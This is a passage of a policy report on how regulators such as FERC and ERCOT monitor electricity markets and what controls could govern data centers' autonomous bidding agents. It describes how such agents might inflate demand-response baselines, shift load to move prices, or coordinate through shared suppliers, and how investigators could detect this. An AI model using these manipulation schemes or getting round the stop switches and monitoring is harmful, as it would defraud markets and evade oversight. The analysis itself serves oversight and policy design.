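The six grid operators that FERC regulates together send it about 39 gigabytes of bids, offers and market results a day. Each operator's database is different, so analysts have to prepare the data before comparing it. FERC also receives trade data from the Intercontinental Exchange, a commodities exchange, and some large traders' financial positions from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The data for the main trading hubs in the western US arrives the next day.

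Each month, staff run 160 screens and dashboards covering more than 44,000 pricing points. A screen is an automated test for a suspicious pattern, such as a company losing money on physical power while holding a larger financial position that gains from the same price change. Several of the screens are relevant to flexible load. They test for trades that raise the value of congestion contracts, for irregular capacity offers, and for odd behavior by batteries and demand response.

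When a screen flags something, an analyst first looks for an ordinary cause in market conditions, and usually finds one. If the analyst finds none, staff examine the conduct more closely and may call the company, at which point FERC counts the matter as an inquiry. If the inquiry doesn't settle the concern, the matter goes to FERC's investigators, who can demand documents and take sworn testimony.

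| Electricity surveillance, fiscal 2025 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Surveillance reviews | 1,920 |
| Inquiries opened | 36 |
| Inquiries referred for investigation | 10 |
| Inquiries closed without referral | 21 |
| Inquiries still open at year end | 5 |

About one review in 190 led to a referral. That ratio shows how much FERC filters out, but not how much misconduct its screens miss. FERC used to count every time a screen flagged something, and JD Supra puts the fiscal 2023 total for gas and electricity at several hundred thousand. It has since stopped because analysts now rely more on adjustable dashboards. FERC issued its fiscal 2026 report on November 19, 2026, and describes it as focused on fraud, manipulation and other misconduct that raises energy costs.

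FERC bases its screens partly on past manipulation cases and its analysts' experience. These screens should work well against an agent that rediscovers an old scheme, but less well against one that finds a new flaw in the rules. FERC employs data scientists and has moved its analysis to cloud computing, but it doesn't mention machine learning in its description of electricity surveillance. A model trained to flag unusual behavior might catch a new scheme, but it would also flag many honest data centers, because their load can change abruptly when a large job starts or ends.

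### Market monitors, self-reports and Texas

Market monitors are at least as important a source of cases as FERC's own screens. They sent FERC 22 referrals in fiscal 2025, and 16 of those led to investigations. FERC opened 24 investigations in total that year. A monitor must refer a matter whenever it has reason to believe someone has broken the market rules. The referral must describe the conduct, the rule and the harm, with enough evidence to justify a closer look.

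The case against Stronghold, the bitcoin miner with its own power plant, began with such a referral. The plant had a duty to offer its full available capacity to PJM, but the company held some back to run the mine. The violation therefore concerned the plant's offers, which PJM receives every day. A data center without a power plant has no similar duty, so its bids contain fewer clues to misconduct.

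Referrals can also come late. FERC's account of American Efficient covers 11 years of conduct, but its investigation began only in May 2021, after referrals from the monitors for PJM and MISO, according to the National Law Review. MISO had disqualified the company two months earlier. Monitors depend on the grid operators for data. In one case that FERC closed in fiscal 2025, an operator had at first failed to provide some documents its monitor requested. FERC found no sign that this was deliberate.

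Companies can also report themselves, which can substantially reduce any penalty. FERC received 153 self-reports in fiscal 2025, 79 of them from grid operators, and most involved fairly minor errors. One demand response provider reported that an administrative mistake had caused incorrect bids and a very small overpayment. FERC closed the matter because the provider had fixed the problem quickly. One grid operator reported that a software fault had kept it from flagging conduct that its market power rules might have covered.

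Self-reporting works only if someone checks. One utility posted a file of error messages in place of its 2019 grid data and didn't discover the mistake until 2025, when an employee tried to open the file. An owner who never compares a bidding agent's payments with the site's meter readings could miss a false load reduction for just as long.

FERC's data from the six operators don't cover ERCOT. ERCOT's market monitor reports suspected violations to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which can investigate and impose penalties. The monitor has more information when ERCOT dispatches the load. The commission may also find it easier than FERC does to complete a case, because FERC dropped several investigations for lack of evidence of intent, while Texas's rule often requires the firm to prove its own defence.

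### What the data leave out

| Information | Who holds it | Does routine surveillance include it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bids, dispatch results and prices | Grid operator | Yes |
| Congestion contracts | Grid operator | Yes |
| Other financial positions in power | Exchanges and the futures regulator | In part |
| The site's metered load | Grid operator if the site sells services to it, otherwise the utility | Sometimes |
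| Job queue, deadlines and delay costs | Data center | No |
| Reason for pausing a job | Data center, if its software records one | No |
| Supplier of the bidding software | Owner and supplier | No |

An investigator can ask for anything in the last three rows, but first needs a reason to suspect the site. If the site buys from a utility, the routine data may not provide that reason. Suppose the utility serves 5,000 MW of load, including the 200 MW data center, and bids for all of it together. If the site pauses 60 MW, the utility's load falls by 1.2%, which looks like an ordinary forecasting error. The utility could find the cause in its own meter data, but it has little reason to look because the site has paid for what it used.

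Data centers are also harder to compare with one another than generators are. FERC once noticed that a gas plant had received more in top-up payments than any other generator that month. It learned from a phone call that the plant was bidding near its costs but hadn't updated the cost estimates the grid operator had on file. Two data centers of the same size can do such different work that neither is a useful benchmark for the other.

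### A baseline inflated by job scheduling

In the earlier example, a site moves 20 MW of batch jobs from the night to the afternoon on the five days that set its baseline. An analyst with hourly meter readings would compare the site's afternoon load on those days with that on other days.

The difference is harder to notice at a site whose load varies more. Suppose afternoon load varies independently from day to day, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 MW. The average of five days then has a standard deviation of about 11 MW, so about 37 in every 1,000 honest sites would show a rise of 20 MW or more by chance. Investigating them all would take as many inquiries as FERC opened for the entire electricity sector in fiscal 2025.

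The night readings help because the site's night load falls by 20 MW on the same days, so the gap between afternoon and night load changes by 40 MW. If night load varies as much as afternoon load, and independently of it, only about 6 in 1,000 honest sites would show a change that large. Jobs that run for days would make false alarms more common, since a single job could raise the load on all five measuring days.

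The analyst could then check whether the jobs moved back to the night after measuring ended, and whether they moved again the next time the operator set a baseline. If a site runs work at expensive times only when those hours count towards its baseline, the pattern is hard to explain by chance.

The innocent explanation is that customers needed the work done that afternoon. Meter readings can't rule this out, but job records might, because they show when each job arrived and when it was due. A job that arrived at 1 p.m. and was due at 6 p.m. had to run that afternoon, while one that had waited since the previous night and wasn't due until the next morning could have run at the usual time.

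In the baseline case that FERC closed in fiscal 2025, a market monitor noticed suspicious conduct and referred a demand response aggregator and one of its sites. Investigators examined whether the site had scheduled its own generator, and the aggregator its offers, to raise the baseline and therefore the capacity payments, but they found too little evidence to go further. Investigators would have even less to check with computing jobs than with a generator, unless the data center kept its records.

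Physical tests of demand response wouldn't solve the problem. In November 2025, FERC accepted stricter testing rules from MISO for consumers that want to avoid a real test and for those that promise to cut their load to a fixed level, according to the Troutman Energy Report. But a site with an inflated baseline can often pass a physical test, because it can pause its jobs even though it overstates how much power it would otherwise have used.

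### A price moved by shifting load between regions

This scheme is the closest to what FERC already screens for, if the company also holds congestion contracts. In the earlier example, a company moves 50 MW of computing from point A to point B, losing money on power to gain more on its contracts.

An investigator would need the company's load at both points, its contracts, the locational prices and the state of the power lines. Rerunning economic dispatch with the 50 MW back at point A would show how much the move changed the price. The investigator could then compare the company's hourly losses on power with its gains on contracts. Such moves would be especially suspicious if the company made them only in months when it held the contracts.

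FERC made a similar comparison when a trader sold power at a loss at Palo Verde, a trading hub in Arizona, while holding a much larger financial position that would gain from a lower price. Staff found the behavior that month unusual for that trader. But the trader's average price was close to the market's, few others were trading, and there was no suspicious early trading, so FERC closed the inquiry.

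The most common innocent explanation is hedging. In SPP's market, one company's trades had long all favoured its larger position in congestion contracts. FERC learned from a call and the company's records that this position was tied to contracts to buy power from particular generators, and accepted the position as a legitimate hedge. If a data center company said instead that it had moved the jobs to use free processors at B, its job records would show whether processors had been free at A too.

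Another possible explanation is error. FERC closed an investigation into a wind farm's inflated offers after the wind farm's staff testified that the offers were a mistake. An owner could say the same about a bidding agent's offers, and investigators would have to find out whether anyone had noticed the profits.

Some of these cases succeed. Green Plains, an ethanol producer, sold natural gas at a loss or for almost no profit while holding larger financial positions that gained from a lower price. In 2025 it agreed to pay a $927,990 penalty and $19,069 in restitution, without admitting or denying a violation. The physical trades and the financial positions were both on record, so investigators could compare them.

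A company that sends electricity from one grid to another has to file an electronic tag, and FERC gains access to about 4,800 new tags every day. No filing is made when a company moves computing jobs instead, although the effect on demand in the two places can be the same. If the jobs go from Texas to Virginia, the Texas monitor sees one load fall and PJM's monitor sees another rise, and each change looks ordinary on its own. FERC has been improving its tools for following one company across several grids, but those tools can only link loads that appear under that company's name.

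Without the financial contracts, shifting load may not break any law. A company that shifts load only to lower its power bill is exercising market power, but FERC's after-the-fact reviews of market power aren't designed for that. They rely on quarterly reports from power sellers and cover regions without an organised market. A market monitor could still estimate the effect on prices and publish the estimate.

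### Coordination through a common supplier

FERC named anticompetitive conduct as an enforcement priority for fiscal 2025. But its tools group trades by owning company, and data centers that share bidding software may have different owners. Each bid identifies the firm that submitted it but doesn't identify the software that set its price.

Shared suppliers are much harder to detect reliably when the analyst doesn't know which supplier serves each data center. Among 50 data centers there are 1,225 possible pairs, so a test for similar bidding that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs would produce about 12 false alarms. An analyst who knows that five suppliers serve ten sites each needs only five comparisons, each between one supplier's clients and all the other sites. Eschenbaum had to infer the suppliers of Australia's batteries, and there would be less evidence for doing this with data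 centers that don't bid publicly.

An analyst who knew which supplier's software each site uses could check whether sites that share a supplier change their bids at the same time more often than other sites do. A site that switches suppliers would provide even better evidence. If its bids start to follow those of the new supplier's clients while its jobs and location stay the same, the software is probably the cause. The analyst could run the same kind of test when a software update reaches one supplier's clients on a known date.

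The innocent explanation is that everyone reacted to the same weather, prices or forecast. Comparing each site with others that have similar work on the same part of the grid would remove much of this effect, but it would not remove the effect of a common forecast from the supplier.

An investigator would need something like the Australian conduct test to find out whether the software sacrifices one client's profit for another's. The test would have to use the cost of delaying jobs instead of the value of stored energy, and only the data center's owner and its customers know that cost. If site 1 pauses work at a price that seems too low, it may be giving up profit to help site 2, or its jobs may just be less urgent that day.

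## What controls could be placed on bidding agents?

The EU already requires firms to limit, test and monitor software that trades wholesale energy, and a large data center in Europe could fall under those rules. US electricity rules regulate bids and load but set almost no requirements for the software that places the bids. Several further controls look easy to add, particularly hard limits on bids and records of the job queue behind them. Nobody appears to have tested any of these controls on bidding agents for data centers, so the arguments for them are based mostly on the failures described in earlier sections.

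### What REMIT requires of trading algorithms

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) revised REMIT, the EU's regulation on wholesale energy markets, and added duties for algorithmic trading. It defines this as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically sets some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. Since May 7, 2024, a firm that trades this way has had to:

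- notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU agency that coordinates energy regulators
- set trading limits and prevent erroneous orders
- test and monitor its systems, and plan for their failure
- keep records for five years

The regulator can ask for a description of the firm's strategies, limits, controls and tests, but it doesn't have to approve the software before the firm uses it.

Many firms seem to have ignored the duty to notify. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) reports that only 671 of 21,169 registered market participants, about 3%, had declared algorithmic trading. On EPEX, a large European power exchange, automated systems accounted for 70% of the traded volume in 2024. A few firms could produce much of that volume, but ACER also finds the number of declarations low compared with what its surveillance analysts observe.

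### Does a data center fall under REMIT?

The 200 MW site from the earlier examples would exceed REMIT's 600 GWh threshold for large consumers even if half its servers were usually idle. ACER's *Guidance on the Application of REMIT* counts the energy a customer would use running its equipment at full power all year, so the threshold is equivalent to 68.5 MW (600,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours). A company has to add together its sites in the same market, and ACER thinks it prudent to count every site in the EU. REMIT also covers contracts to provide demand response, for which ACER gives no size threshold.

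However, the duties for algorithms apply to orders. A data center that pays the real-time price and lets software pause jobs when power is expensive doesn't place an order, so these duties probably don't apply to it. Yet this arrangement is the most likely to cause growing price swings.

The duty to notify still applies when the software is bought from a supplier. ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024) applies this duty to all third-party trading algorithms, however simple. It exempts programs that only suggest trades, if a person checks each suggestion before acting on it.

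### What the rules for financial trading add

REMIT's article on algorithms follows one in MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, according to Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?* MiFID II's detailed technical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). These rules apply to investment firms, so they wouldn't normally bind a data center that buys physical power, but they show what REMIT's general wording might mean in practice.

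| | REMIT | MiFID II technical rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits | "Appropriate" limits | Automatic blocks based on price, order value, order size and number of messages |
| Testing | Full testing | A test system separate from live trading, and yearly stress tests at twice the recent peak volume |
| Monitoring | Proper monitoring | Live monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| Software changes | No specific rule | A record of who made and who approved each material change |
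| Failure | A continuity plan | The ability to cancel all open orders immediately, and to shut down without disrupting the market |

ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published non-binding guidance on these rules in February. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a firm must be able to suspend a third party's algorithm without the supplier's consent, and its algorithms should be explainable. Explainability would be fairly easy to achieve with an optimiser but difficult with a reinforcement learning controller.

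### Would the EU AI Act apply?

The EU AI Act would probably not treat a bidding agent as high-risk, the category with the most demanding duties. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that AI used in supplying electricity falls into this category only if it is a "safety component". An example from digital infrastructure is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the safety-component requirement a narrow gateway because the draft guidelines require a system to meet several conditions at once.

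A bidding agent's purpose is to lower a bill or earn revenue, even though its failure could disturb the grid. Software that a grid operator relied on to cut load safely in an emergency would be closer to counting as high-risk under the EU AI Act. CMS notes that AI used for financial trading isn't on the Act's high-risk list either, though ESMA has pointed out that the list is open to review each year.

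The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. Those for the group that includes electricity supply will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028.

### What US rules require

The FERC and ERCOT rules described in earlier sections, including ERCOT's cap on load bids, do not require an owner to test a bidding agent, record the reasons for its bids or be able to switch it off. The owner has an indirect incentive to test, because due diligence can be a defence under some of the rules on false information.

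The US Securities and Exchange Commission goes further. Since 2011, it has required brokers that give customers access to stock exchanges to block erroneous orders with controls the brokers run themselves. The rule doesn't apply to grid operators' auctions.

### Hard limits on bids

A separate program between the agent and the grid operator could reject any bid outside set limits. For the 200 MW site, the limits might be 250 MW of load, a price of $1,430 per MWh and a ramp rate of 12 MW per minute. The program would catch many input errors and prevent sudden swings in load.

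The limits only work if the agent can't change them and its owner can't loosen them whenever they become inconvenient. Under the European Commission's technical rules, when a client trades through another firm's connection, only the firm providing the connection may change the limits. In ERCOT, the scheduling entity that submits a data center's bids could have the same role.

A program that can block an agent's bids is cheap, but blocking a bid can do more harm than accepting it. Under NPRR1188, ERCOT would replace the missing bid with one that keeps the site running at almost any price. When the program blocks a bid, it should therefore send a simple bid curve that people have approved in advance.

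Limits that are too tight would also block useful bids, since a job close to its deadline can be worth far more than usual. Nor do limits prevent schemes made up of ordinary bids. For example, an agent that inflates a baseline with 20 MW of batch jobs would stay well below a 250 MW limit.

### Testing in a market simulator

Before releasing an agent, its owner could run it in a simulated market and change one condition at a time. If the agent moves night jobs into the afternoon only when the simulated market pays for reductions below a baseline, it is inflating its baseline. The owner could also check for collusion with the punishment test from the earlier experiments, forcing a simulated rival to undercut the agent and then raise its price.

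A clean test result rules out only frequent faults. If an agent misbehaves on none of n independent test days, the owner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 3,000 clean days, the agent could still misbehave about once in 1,000 days. At that rate, a supplier with 20 sites would see misbehavior about every 50 days. This estimate holds only if the simulated days and rivals resemble real ones.

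The owner has to repeat the tests when the software changes. According to CMS, ESMA's guidance requires a new test after any change that may alter an algorithm's behavior. By that standard, an agent that learns from each day's results would arguably need a test every day. The owner could instead freeze the agent and retrain it a few times a year, but it would adapt more slowly to new prices and jobs.

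Building a realistic simulator would be the main expense. MiFID II's rules let firms use a test system that an exchange or supplier provides, and a grid operator could offer one to small data centers.

### Records of each bid

An owner could save each bid together with the price forecast, job queue, delay costs and software version that produced it. These records would fill the largest gap in today's surveillance data. REMIT's five-year record-keeping duty covers strategies, limits, controls and tests, but doesn't clearly extend to the job queue behind each bid. Dhakal and colleagues describe a similar gap in grid planning, where a data center's load depends partly on internal policies that the utility can't see unless the two exchange models and live data.

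Storing the agent's bidding records would cost very little. If each record takes 1 megabyte and the agent bids every five minutes, five years of records take about 526 gigabytes. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, since a job queue can reveal what a data center's customers are doing. The owner could keep the records and give them to investigators only on request.

An owner under suspicion might alter the records before investigators see them. To prevent this, the site could send the market monitor a digital fingerprint of each record when it bids. The fingerprint is a short code that doesn't reveal the record's contents but no longer matches if anyone edits the record. It wouldn't help if the deadlines in the records were false from the start, so investigators would still have to compare a sample of records with customer contracts.

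### Baselines that scheduling can't shift

A grid operator can also change the payment so that an agent gains less from rescheduling jobs. The simplest method is to compare a site's use with what it bought day-ahead, which requires no baseline. A site that overbuys by 20 MWh to exaggerate its reduction must pay for the extra energy, and it profits only if the real-time price is higher than the day-ahead price.

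If a programme needs a baseline, the operator could choose the measuring days at random after they have passed. In the earlier example, moving 20 MW of batch jobs into the afternoon costs $1,600 a day. With five known measuring days, the site spends $8,000 and earns $40,000 from a single event. If the operator instead picks five of the past 60 days at random, the site has to move the jobs on all 60 to be sure of the same baseline, which costs $96,000 and takes three events to recover. The jobs would then normally run in the afternoon, so pausing them during an event would be a real reduction.

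Random days would make payments to honest sites less predictable, because the operator might pick days when a site was unusually quiet. Day-ahead purchases can't replace baselines everywhere, because a grid operator buying capacity needs to know how far a site can cut its load months or years later. Neither method stops a company from moving jobs to a nearby site outside the programme.

### Controls on shared suppliers

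A supplier that bids for several competing data centers could keep each client's data separate. REMIT already creates some pressure to do this because, under the European Parliament and Council's revision, details of a client's pending orders can count as inside information when the client gives them to a firm that trades on its behalf. A supplier could therefore be engaging in insider trading if it used one client's pending bids to improve another's and the information was likely to affect prices significantly.

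Separation would make forecasts somewhat less accurate, and it might not stop the software from protecting rival clients' profits. As in the Australian battery example, software that has only one client's data may attribute to that client a price drop that several caused together. A supplier could avoid this by estimating each client's effect on the price by rerunning economic dispatch with only that client's bid changed.

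With a register of bidding software, market monitors would know which sites to compare. From October 29, 2027, ACER will receive a code identifying the algorithm behind each standard trade. Regulators will be able to use it to identify a shared supplier only if they can link the codes that the supplier's clients report. A register would cost little, but the 671 declarations made under REMIT suggest that someone would have to check whether firms had registered.

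A cap on each supplier's market share is harder to justify. The 30% threshold from Eschenbaum's battery study isn't known to mark a danger point for data centers, and the relevant share changes whenever a different power line reaches capacity. If five equal sites sit behind one line at capacity, a 30% cap allows each supplier to serve only one of them. The owners would need five suppliers, some of them probably worse, and all five might buy the same price forecast. A high market share would be a better reason for closer monitoring than for a ban.

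### Staggered recovery

Staggering the restart of postponed work would prevent a sudden jump in demand, but it wouldn't necessarily lower the peak. In the earlier example, 20 sites pause 60 MW each for three hours and then restart together, which raises their combined load from 2,800 to 5,000 MW. If they restart in four groups, half an hour apart, the load rises in steps of 550 MW.

But each site has at least 180 MWh of postponed work and 50 MW of headroom, so it runs at full power for at least 3.6 hours. The last group starts before the first has finished, so the combined load still reaches 5,000 MW. Limiting each site to 225 MW would keep the peak at 4,500 MW, but clearing 180 MWh would then take 7.2 hours, and some jobs might miss their deadlines.

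This control matters most for sites that respond to prices without bidding, and after an emergency order ends. A voluntary scheme could easily fail, because the site that restarts first gets the cheapest power.

### A stop switch that doesn't cause a jump

The stop switch in MiFID II's rules cancels a firm's open orders. That isn't enough for a data center, because its servers keep running after its bids disappear. A safer switch would take these steps:

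1. Stop the agent and hold the site's load at its present level.
2. Replace the agent's bids with a bid curve that people approved beforehand.
3. Keep following dispatch and emergency orders.
4. Move to a fixed job schedule at a limited ramp rate.

Shutting off the agent requires a simple backup scheduler that works without it, and regular drills to show that the backup works. While the backup is running, the site will pay more for power and may finish some jobs late.

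Stopping many agents at once could disturb the grid. Suppose a supplier finds a fault while all 20 of its sites have their flexible work paused. If every site immediately returned to its normal 200 MW, demand would jump by 1,200 MW. At 5 cents per additional megawatt, the price would rise by $60. If the switch used to stop the agents cut power to the servers instead, the grid would lose 2,800 MW of demand, close to the size of the first loss in Virginia in July 2026.

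Limiting each site to 6 MW per minute would spread the return over ten minutes, but the combined load would still rise by 120 MW per minute. The supplier should therefore warn the grid operator and release the sites in groups, unless the faulty agents would do more harm in the meantime. The supplier also has to protect the switch, because an attacker who controlled it could cause the jump deliberately.

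### Why people can't approve every bid

Five-minute dispatch produces 288 decisions a day. If a person spent two minutes reviewing each one, a single site would require 9.6 hours of review a day, spread across day and night. Twenty sites would require 192 hours, or 24 eight-hour shifts. A reviewer who approved almost every bid would probably stop reading them carefully. Waiting for approval would also make the agent's information older, and in the earlier price example, delay made the swings grow.

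Having a person approve each trade could weaken oversight if the approval is superficial. A firm might argue that because a person presses a button each time, its software only suggests trades and needs no notification under REMIT. According to CMS, ESMA takes a stricter view of financial trading, which it treats as algorithmic if an algorithm sets an order's price or size, even if a person intervenes before the order goes out.

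Human approval is more useful for things that change less often, such as the agent's objective, its limits and each new version. The European Commission's technical rules already require someone chosen by senior management to authorise a new algorithm or a substantial update. People can then handle exceptions, such as deciding whether to restart an agent after several blocked bids.

### Are new rules necessary?

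The first argument against new rules is their cost. Suppose the 200 MW site pauses all its flexible work for 200 hours a year, when power costs $120 per MWh. It gains $44 on each of the 40 MWh it bid at $76 and $59 on each of the 20 MWh it bid at $61, or $2,940 an hour and $588,000 a year. A few compliance staff could cost that much. If they did, many owners would stop bidding and run their servers at full power, and the grid would lose the flexibility.

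Clients could share much of the cost, since a supplier can build the limits, records and stop switch once for all of them. New sites also have a stronger reason to accept rules, since flexibility can get them connected to the grid earlier. The objection is more convincing for small sites and for existing data centers, which gain only a lower power bill.

If rules apply only to orders, data center owners might stop submitting them and instead adjust their load to the market price. Regulators could prevent this by applying the rules to any software that controls more than a certain number of megawatts, with lighter duties for sites that bid into economic dispatch.

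Opponents can also argue that existing law is enough. In 2024, Spain's regulator penalised three energy firms for using bots to flood the intraday market with mostly invalid orders, though the decisions were open to appeal. According to ACER, the firms allegedly meant to slow the exchange's processing so that their genuine orders would be first in the queue when more capacity to France became available. The regulator relied on the ordinary ban on manipulation, and the conduct ended more than a year before REMIT's duties for algorithms took effect. The exchange had also started monitoring bots in 2022, and from March 2023 it ranked orders by price instead of arrival time, which removed the reward for flooding it.

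This is good evidence that a regulator can punish automated manipulation without special rules for software. But the exchange received all of those orders, while a grid operator doesn't receive a data center's job queue. A record-keeping requirement would make existing law easier to enforce without banning anything new. Existing law is also weaker against tacit collusion, and it can't reverse a disturbance to the grid.

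Automated trading has benefits that heavy regulation could reduce. According to Bird & Bird, the Dutch competition regulator found that it can make prices more efficient and trading easier, but can also increase volatility and the risk of manipulation. ACER wants to keep the efficiency gains while enforcement catches up (Bulusu, 2026, *ACER highlights ‘balanced approach’ to regulate algo trading in energy markets*). The industry has also written its own guidance. Nord Pool, a power exchange, has included a chapter on algorithmic trading in its *REMIT Best Practice Report* (2026) since 2020, four years before the EU changed the law.

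It may also be too early for detailed rules, because hardly any data centers use autonomous bidding agents and rules written now could fit the eventual products badly. Caps on suppliers' market share and compulsory simulator tests depend on facts nobody has yet, so there is good reason to postpone them. The case for postponing record-keeping is weaker, because nobody can later reconstruct a job queue that the data center didn't save.
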